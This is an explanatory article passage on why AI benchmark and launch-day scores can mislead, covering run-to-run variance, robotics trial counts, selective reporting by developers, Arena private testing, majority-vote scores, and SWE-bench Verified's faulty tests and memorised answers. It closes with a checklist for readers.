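Even those repeats would leave uncertainty about how an agent would do on other tasks. One of their agents, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The standard error for a single run of 500 tasks, which also reflects the chance selection of tasks, is about 2.1 points, so roughly half the variance came from the runs and half from the tasks. Averaging ten runs would therefore reduce the standard error for similar tasks only to about 1.6 points. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes that every agent test report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance that comes from the tasks.

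Repeated runs can differ even at temperature zero, which in theory makes a model repeat itself exactly. Rounding errors depend on how a server groups and divides its calculations, and a tiny difference can change which word the model picks. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens and then diverged. In the first run, it wrote that it would "search for" a piece of code, looked in a single file, and didn't fix the bug. In the second, it wrote that it would "check" the source code, searched a whole directory, and fixed the bug.

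A lower temperature can also change the ability the tester wants to measure. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores steadier.

Other agent tests show even larger differences. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave a coding agent four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images. They varied its instructions, time limit, model and other settings, and ran every combination five times. In 42% of combinations, the agent finished in some runs but not others. The time limits were only 5 to 20 minutes, so many of the unfinished runs were probably close to finishing. Wiedmann and colleagues concluded that comparing set-ups reliably takes about five runs of each.

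A significance test doesn't help if it ignores variation between runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers took one score from each of two identical systems and tested the difference. Up to 26% of these comparisons were significant at the 5% level. The test correctly compared two particular sets of answers, but a single run of each system can't show how much its answers change from run to run.

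### Robotics: from videos to counted trials

Testing a real robot takes much longer than getting an answer from a chatbot, and someone has to put the objects back after each trial, so robotics has relied heavily on videos and small numbers of trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, warns that when the success rate is near 50%, ten trials of a task leave a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way. It recommends at least 100 trials to draw conclusions about a single task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that a difference between success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials may be noise. Two equally good robots would differ by at least that much about 60% of the time.

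The Toyota Research Institute set a much higher standard in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). A large behaviour model learns to control a robot from recorded demonstrations of many tasks. The institute trained such models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, then fine-tuned them with further training on single tasks. It compared them with programs that had learned only the one task. The tasks ranged from putting a kiwi in the centre of a table to coring and slicing an apple.

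The team ran 50 real trials of each program on each task under each condition, 1,800 in all, plus more than 47,000 in simulation. The person running a real trial didn't know which program was in control. The team grouped the trials into bundles and, within each bundle, ran every program once from the same starting arrangement, in random order. The operator put the objects back in the same places by matching the live camera picture to a transparent image of the original scene. Using the same arrangement for every program gave the comparison the advantage of paired tasks, and the random order kept changes in the light from favouring one program.

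The operators scored each trial with a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other staff checked about 27% of the trials and disagreed about success in 2.3% of those.

Averaged over tasks, the fine-tuned models succeeded more often than the single-task programs and needed only a fifth to a third as much data to perform as well. The advantage grew when conditions changed. In simulation, the fine-tuned model was significantly better on three of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, and on ten when the lighting, textures and camera positions were altered. Without fine-tuning, the large models had no consistent advantage.

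With 50 trials, a success rate near 50% still has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, which is why many single-task comparisons were inconclusive. The Toyota team also tested only particular trained copies of each program, and because training involves chance, another copy might have done better or worse. After the tests, the team found a data-processing error in the models' training. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, but a smaller check in simulation found that the error had little effect under normal conditions. The team could measure many of the effects only because it had used more trials than usual, and it warned of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise."

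A sequential test can save trials by letting the tester check the results along the way and stop early if they are clear. Its thresholds are strict enough to allow for the repeated checks, unlike the practice of simply stopping when the results look good. *Physical AI* reports savings of up to 32%, and the Toyota team used such a test to compare success rates.

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, prioritized variety instead. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own scenes and tasks, then ran two control programs one after the other without knowing which was which. They recorded which program they preferred and how far each program got in the task. The project ranked seven programs from 612 such comparisons.

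To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five programs on each task, which made 4,284 trials. The pairwise ranking matched the ranking from all these trials better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per program did. That comparison favoured RoboArena somewhat, because the full set of trials used the same scenes as the pairs. The pairwise ranking was already good after about 100 comparisons. But evaluators who choose their own tasks can't easily isolate the effect of one change, such as moving the camera. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that Goodhart's law could affect their rankings. They consider this less likely while robots' abilities are limited, and recommend that future work check whether such rankings still match real-world performance.

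*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another survey, criticises RoboArena for reporting neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per program. It also applies the point about tasks and repeats to robots, arguing that evidence that a robot can handle unfamiliar objects depends on how many unfamiliar objects are tested. A hundred attempts to pick up the same new mug mostly show how well the robot handles that mug.

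### What an average leaves out

An average score can stay steady across runs while the results on individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of a coding agent under the same setup, with a mean overall score of 67.3 out of 100 and a standard deviation of only 0.9. Yet of the 32 combinations of task and simulated user, the agent passed 15 in every run, failed one in every run, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others.

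Two benchmarks can also have the same average for different reasons. According to NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models did well on some questions and badly on others, but their results on each question were fairly consistent across runs. On the arguments, they were more likely to answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Asking each question several times and taking the most common answer would probably help more with the arguments.

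Reporting pass@k (the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds) and pass^k (the chance that all k succeed) beside the mean helps show how much an agent's success rate varies between problems. If DeepSWE-preview had had the same 34.4% chance on every software problem, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 0.5%. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 52.9% and 15.5%, so the agent solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never. A customer whose problems resemble the first group would see it succeed far more often than the mean suggests.

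The best score is a poor figure to report on its own because it can hide much lower scores from other runs. In one task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, Anthropic's Opus and Alibaba's Qwen both had a best score of 0.80 in three runs, but Qwen scored only 0.10 in another. The benchmark resets the software before each run, so leftover changes from an earlier attempt can't explain the low score.

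A good average can also hide a systematic failure. In one of the Toyota simulations, a fine-tuned model had to turn a cup upside down, and in 89 of 200 trials the robot never moved from its starting position. The model still had a better average over all tasks than the single-task programs.

A test may miss rare failures. If a system succeeds in all of 100 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is three divided by the number of runs, so showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The average also counts every failure equally, whether the agent leaves a job unfinished or deletes the customer's files. Testers should report the number of serious failures separately and deliberately try to cause them.

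A report should also give the cost per solved problem. DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 of 52.9% looks much better than its mean of 34.4%, but a user who always makes five attempts pays for about 9.5 runs per solved problem, compared with 2.9 for a user who makes one. A user with tests that can detect a success could reduce the difference by stopping at the first one.

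## Checking benchmark scores for selection

Averaging many runs removes most of the luck from a score, but the developer still chooses which benchmark results to publish, which version of the model to enter, which rivals to show beside it and how many attempts each model gets. Any of these choices can make a table misleading even if every number in it is correct.

### Choosing the benchmarks, the rivals and the prompt

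Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* collects examples from launches up to mid-2024. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it published scores on only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used when it launched Claude 3. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Claude on the other four. If two models are equally good and each of ten benchmarks is a coin toss between them, a developer has a 38% chance of finding at least six on which its own model leads. Leading on all six published benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model is better if its developer picked the six.

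The choice of rival model can matter as much. When Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4, it used the scores OpenAI had published for the original version in March 2023. OpenAI was already offering a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had results. Chan didn't think the comparison was unreasonable, since companies often update their models without publishing new scores. Chan still found Opus slightly better in use.

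When OpenAI compared GPT-4o with other models on MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions, it prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step. The other models had no such prompt. GPT-4o scored 88.7% with the prompt and 87.2% without it. Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8%, so most of GPT-4o's 1.9-point lead came from the prompt, and only 0.4 points remain without it. The caption to the comparison mentioned the prompt but didn't make clear that the other models had gone without it.

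A chart can then make any remaining gap look larger. On a bar chart whose axis starts at 86%, a bar for 88.7% is more than three times as tall as one for 86.8%.

Developers may prefer a low score on a safety test, so readers should also look for choices that make a model seem weaker. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon, and reported no statistically significant effect. Chan objects that OpenAI treated the stages as five unrelated tests when they were parts of one task, which set a much stricter threshold for significance at each stage. With the stages added together, the improvement for experts was significant.

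### The 27 private models before Llama 4

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operators, known in 2025 as LMArena and now as Arena, turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. This method uses the same curve as the Elo formula but fits all the votes at once. Because users write new prompts every day, the test looks hard to prepare for.

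In April 2025 Meta launched the model Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's announcement, quoted by Willison, gave an Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version." According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, that put it above GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Meta had released a different version to the public, which ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, as Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports. LMArena said in a statement, also reproduced by Willison, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to voters.

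Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of about two million votes with battles they had collected from the site between January and March 2025. They found that Meta had tried 27 private models on the main leaderboard in March alone, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard over the three months, and academic labs had none.

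A company could test several models under anonymous names, see their ratings privately, and publish only the one it liked best. This is best-of-N selection among models instead of runs. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because its developer could choose among several versions while the other developer submitted only one.

The size of the gain is much less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives two figures, about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 points from 20. By the best-of-N formula, the first figure requires the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second only about 27. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had picked the spread arbitrarily. The objection is fair, because the size of the simulated gain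 depends on the spread.

Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That was true, but best-of-N selection exploits this kind of noise. If a company entered 27 identical models and each rating were this noisy, the highest would be about 21 points above the models' true rating.

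The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, both strong in internal tests. They scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them. A gap of 38 points is slightly more than chance usually produces, so part of it probably reflected a real difference between the versions.

LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. A rating based on 3,000 votes between equal models has a standard error of about six points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models should score about 14 points too high, or somewhat less if voters declare many ties. Luck alone would therefore produce a gain of about the size LMArena estimated. LMArena is right that this advantage fades as new users vote, because their votes don't favour the lucky model.

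Fresh votes don't remove real differences between the versions, though. LMArena sees no problem with this, because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But a company that tries 27 versions can pick the one voters like most, which gives it an advantage over a company that enters only one. The higher rating may also reflect a more charming style rather than greater ability, as Llama 4's chat version suggests. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response on social media didn't address this point.

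The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred companies. LMArena says it published the policy in March 2024, lets every company submit as many models as its system can handle, and had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Several of the researchers disclosed that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Even if LMArena published the policy, it could have favoured companies that knew how to use it.

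Private tests also give developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 models with downloadable weights combined. To test how much such data helps, they trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a rival on a set of 500 Arena-style prompts, and the copy with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. On MMLU, the second copy did slightly worse than the first. LMArena pointed out that another language model, not human voters, had judged these answers, so the experiment doesn't measure a gain on the live site. But it shows that training on the kind of prompts a test uses can double a score without any sign of broader ability.

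The operators have since changed some of their rules. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 30, 2026, Arena marks the rating of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. Developers of models that appear on the site before their public launch must confirm in writing that they will release the same model. These rules address luck and substitutions like Meta's, but companies may still test several versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to set a public limit on private testing, such as three versions at a time. The 2026 policy includes neither measure.

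### One attempt against 64

In February 2025, xAI announced that its Grok 3 model scored 93.3% on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) labels the score "cons@64," which means the model answered each question 64 times and submitted its most common answer. xAI's chart also showed a score of 86.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which was not based on such a vote.

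| Model | Score from single attempts | Score from a vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | Not in xAI's chart |

Data Phoenix reported the single-attempt scores for the two Grok models. Both score below o3-mini-high when every model gets one attempt, but above it when the Grok models get 64 attempts and o3-mini-high gets one. An AIME exam has 15 questions, so Grok 3's headline lead of 6.7 points equals one question.

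A majority vote needs no answer key, so 93.3% is a valid result for someone willing to pay for 64 answers, but it isn't comparable to a rival's score from a single answer. OpenAI employees complained about the comparison, though LatestLY (2025) notes that OpenAI had earlier published similar charts of its own models.

Versions of a product can differ in the same way. Scientific American reported that xAI's next model, Grok 4, scored 25.4% on a hard academic test called Humanity's Last Exam, 38.6% with tools, and 44.4% in a "Heavy" version that runs several agents. The regular version cost $30 a month and the Heavy version $300, so the highest score was a poor guide to what most subscribers would get.

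By 2026, disputes were more often about the harness than about voting, as with ARC-AGI-3. If one company's model had a better harness than the others in a launch table, the table would repeat the problem with Grok 3's chart, even if every column were accurately labeled "one attempt".

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

A benchmark's tasks can also lose their value over time. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a real bug report from a public software project and must change the code to fix the bug. Hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI published this benchmark in August 2024, after engineers had checked 1,699 tasks from an older version and kept 500. It became a standard item in launch announcements.

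On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites faulty tests and leaked answers as the reasons.

OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one for faults. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the bug report never mentions that name, so a programmer who fixed the bug correctly but chose another name would fail. In another, the report describes one bug, but the tests check for three.

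The 59.4% figure is easy to misquote because it covers only the tasks OpenAI reviewed, which were ones o3 had trouble with. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. There may be more among the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't review. If those 82 were truly impossible, no model could score above about 84%, and the best published score had reached 80.9%.

However, models can pass an unfair test if they have memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the bug report didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that the real software had added it in a later version. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score rose over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

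OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. Google's Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and produced details of the bug report and the correct fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5 had access to the answers during the test, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed them. OpenAI published striking examples for each model but didn't report how many tasks each one had memorized, so readers can't tell how much of any score came from memorization.

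OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Automated reviewers supervised by a researcher flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks, and human engineers flagged 249. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have tests so loose that an incomplete fix passes, and the model may have passed others from memory.

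Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed." Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also says that Epoch runs 484 of the 500 tasks and made major changes to its harness in February 2026, so scores from before and after the changes aren't directly comparable.

### Pelicans and one-prompt Minecraft

Some of the best-known tests consist of a single task. For years the programmer Simon Willison has asked each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, a picture written in code. After a recent OpenAI launch, the blog kuber.studio described a feed full of the same few demos, including the pelican, a ball bouncing in a rotating box and a *Minecraft* copy made from one prompt. The blog calls them "demo-benchmarks" and argues that developers have weeks to prepare for a famous task that never changes.

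These showpieces also have no scoring rule, so a version of *Minecraft* may be anything from a field of blocks to a game with caves and monsters. Viewers rarely learn how many attempts came before the one they see.

It is harder to show that a developer has prepared for a particular test. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, argues that a developer who trained for his test would get caught. If a model drew a suspiciously good pelican on a bicycle, Willison would ask it to draw other animals on other vehicles.

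In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) ran this check on seven models. He combined eight animals with six vehicles and asked each model for three drawings of every combination, 1,008 in all. Another model rated each drawing from 1 to 5. Pelicans ranked sixth among the animals, bicycles fifth among the vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd among the 48 combinations.

Pelicans and bicycles may be hard to draw, so Castillo also estimated whether any developer did better on the famous combination than its other drawings would predict. None did significantly better. However, with three drawings per combination, the margin of error was about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, so the analysis could have missed a modest boost. The method also compares each developer with the average of the seven, so if all seven had trained on pelicans to the same extent, it would have attributed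 the effect to the natural difficulty of the drawing.

Castillo concludes that there is little evidence of training for this one prompt. He couldn't rule out that developers train on SVG drawings in general, which he says Google does openly. Such training would improve the drawings for all 48 combinations. A customer who wants drawings would benefit from it, but someone who takes the pelican as a sign of general intelligence would be misled.

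Changing the request is an easy defence that also works for the other showpieces. Asking for a block-building game with sideways gravity is a better test than asking for *Minecraft*, since the model's training data probably included many copies of *Minecraft*.

### Whether a benchmark measures what its name promises

A test with secret tasks and flawless scoring can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the University of Oxford, reviews the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. It reports that many lacked a clear, agreed definition of the abstract qualities they were meant to measure, such as reasoning or harmlessness, and that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

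The concerns raised in the review include tests that mix the intended skill with another one, as ChessArena would have mixed chess with formatting if it had allowed no retries. The review covers benchmarks in research papers, most of which never appear in a launch announcement, so its percentages don't describe the typical launch table. For any score, though, a reader can ask what besides the named skill could raise or lower it.

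The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts much of this criticism but still defends benchmarks. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning," according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. His main argument is that models often rank in the same order on a different set of questions, even if a score such as 76% applies only to the original set.

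The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, where a neural network's victory in 2012 set off the current era of AI. Developers had competed on the same photographs for years, so the ranking could have reflected mostly tuning to the test. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs by the same method. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept nearly the same order. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a data set with different categories and messier labels. When they retrained well-known designs on it, the designs ranked as they had on ImageNet.

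This result means that a worn-out benchmark can still identify the better model, provided its faults affect all entrants about equally. The ImageNet models had all learned from the same training photographs, but each developer of a language model chooses its own training data, and one may have trained its model much more for a given test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) therefore propose training every model on the same preparatory data before testing it. They found that rankings from different benchmarks then agreed much better. Outsiders can't easily do this with models whose weights are secret.

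A broken task that no model can pass lowers every model's score on SWE-bench Verified by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. Leaked answers change the ranking if one model has memorized more of them than another. Private testing on the Arena distorts the ranking most directly, because it helps a company that enters 27 versions but not its rivals.

### What each remedy prevents

The usual remedies each work against different kinds of selection.

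| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test set | Memorised answers and rehearsal of the exact tasks | Developers can enter many versions and keep the best. Outsiders can't look for faulty tasks. |
| Fresh tasks | Memorised answers, even after old tasks leak | Models can get unequal attempts. A new set may be easier or harder than the last. |
| Full logs of all runs | Hidden retries, unreported human help and some cases of memory passing for skill | The developer may leave out runs or whole models that it discarded. |
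| Independent tester | Unequal settings and selective reporting of runs | The tasks may have leaked. The developer may supply a special version. |
| Publication of every version's score | Selection of the luckiest or most popular version | Developers can still tune all their versions to the test. |

Grok 3's exam was a week old when xAI announced the score, so leaked answers were unlikely, but using new questions did not remove the effect of the 64 attempts. Some of the Arena's prompts are repeats. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the following month.

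Independent testing is the best remedy for unequal settings. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that the model scored lower on Epoch AI's test of difficult mathematics than OpenAI had first stated. In February 2026 the team behind SWE-bench ran the current models with one shared agent, and Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed results that were not self-reported by the developers. Four days later OpenAI published evidence that models had memorised answers from the same collection of tasks. The shared agent made the comparison fairer, but it could not correct for memorised answers.

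Benchmark maintainers can't publish full logs while keeping the tasks secret, because a complete log reveals the task. They can instead keep the current tasks secret and publish both tasks and logs after replacing those tasks with new ones. Outsiders can then find the faults, as OpenAI's engineers did, but too late to correct the launch-day headlines.

### An order of checks for a launch-day table

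The first four checks take minutes and need only the announcement, its footnotes and a few older announcements. The others take longer, and a reader can skip them if the first four rule out the comparison.

1. Check that the model in the table is the one people can use. Words such as "experimental" or "heavy" are a reason to look for a separate score for the ordinary version.
2. Compare the number of attempts, tools, effort settings and prompts across the columns. If they differ, use only the figures that match, such as 77.3% and 86.6% for Grok 3 and o3-mini-high.
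3. Check that the rivals are current versions, and compare their scores with those their own developers published.
4. Compare the list of benchmarks with the one from the developer's previous launch, which is a rough substitute for a registered plan. A missing benchmark may mean a bad score, or a sensible retirement like that of SWE-bench Verified.
5. Search for audits of the benchmarks that matter most to the claim. High scores on a test with known faults can't separate the leading models.
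6. Convert the gap into tasks. One point on a 500-task benchmark is five tasks, less than the difference between two runs of the same agent in many tests.
7. Look for an independent run under equal conditions, which may take days or weeks to appear.
8. Try the model on private tasks. Chan suggests keeping a set of problems from one's own work that current models can't solve, and giving it to each new model.
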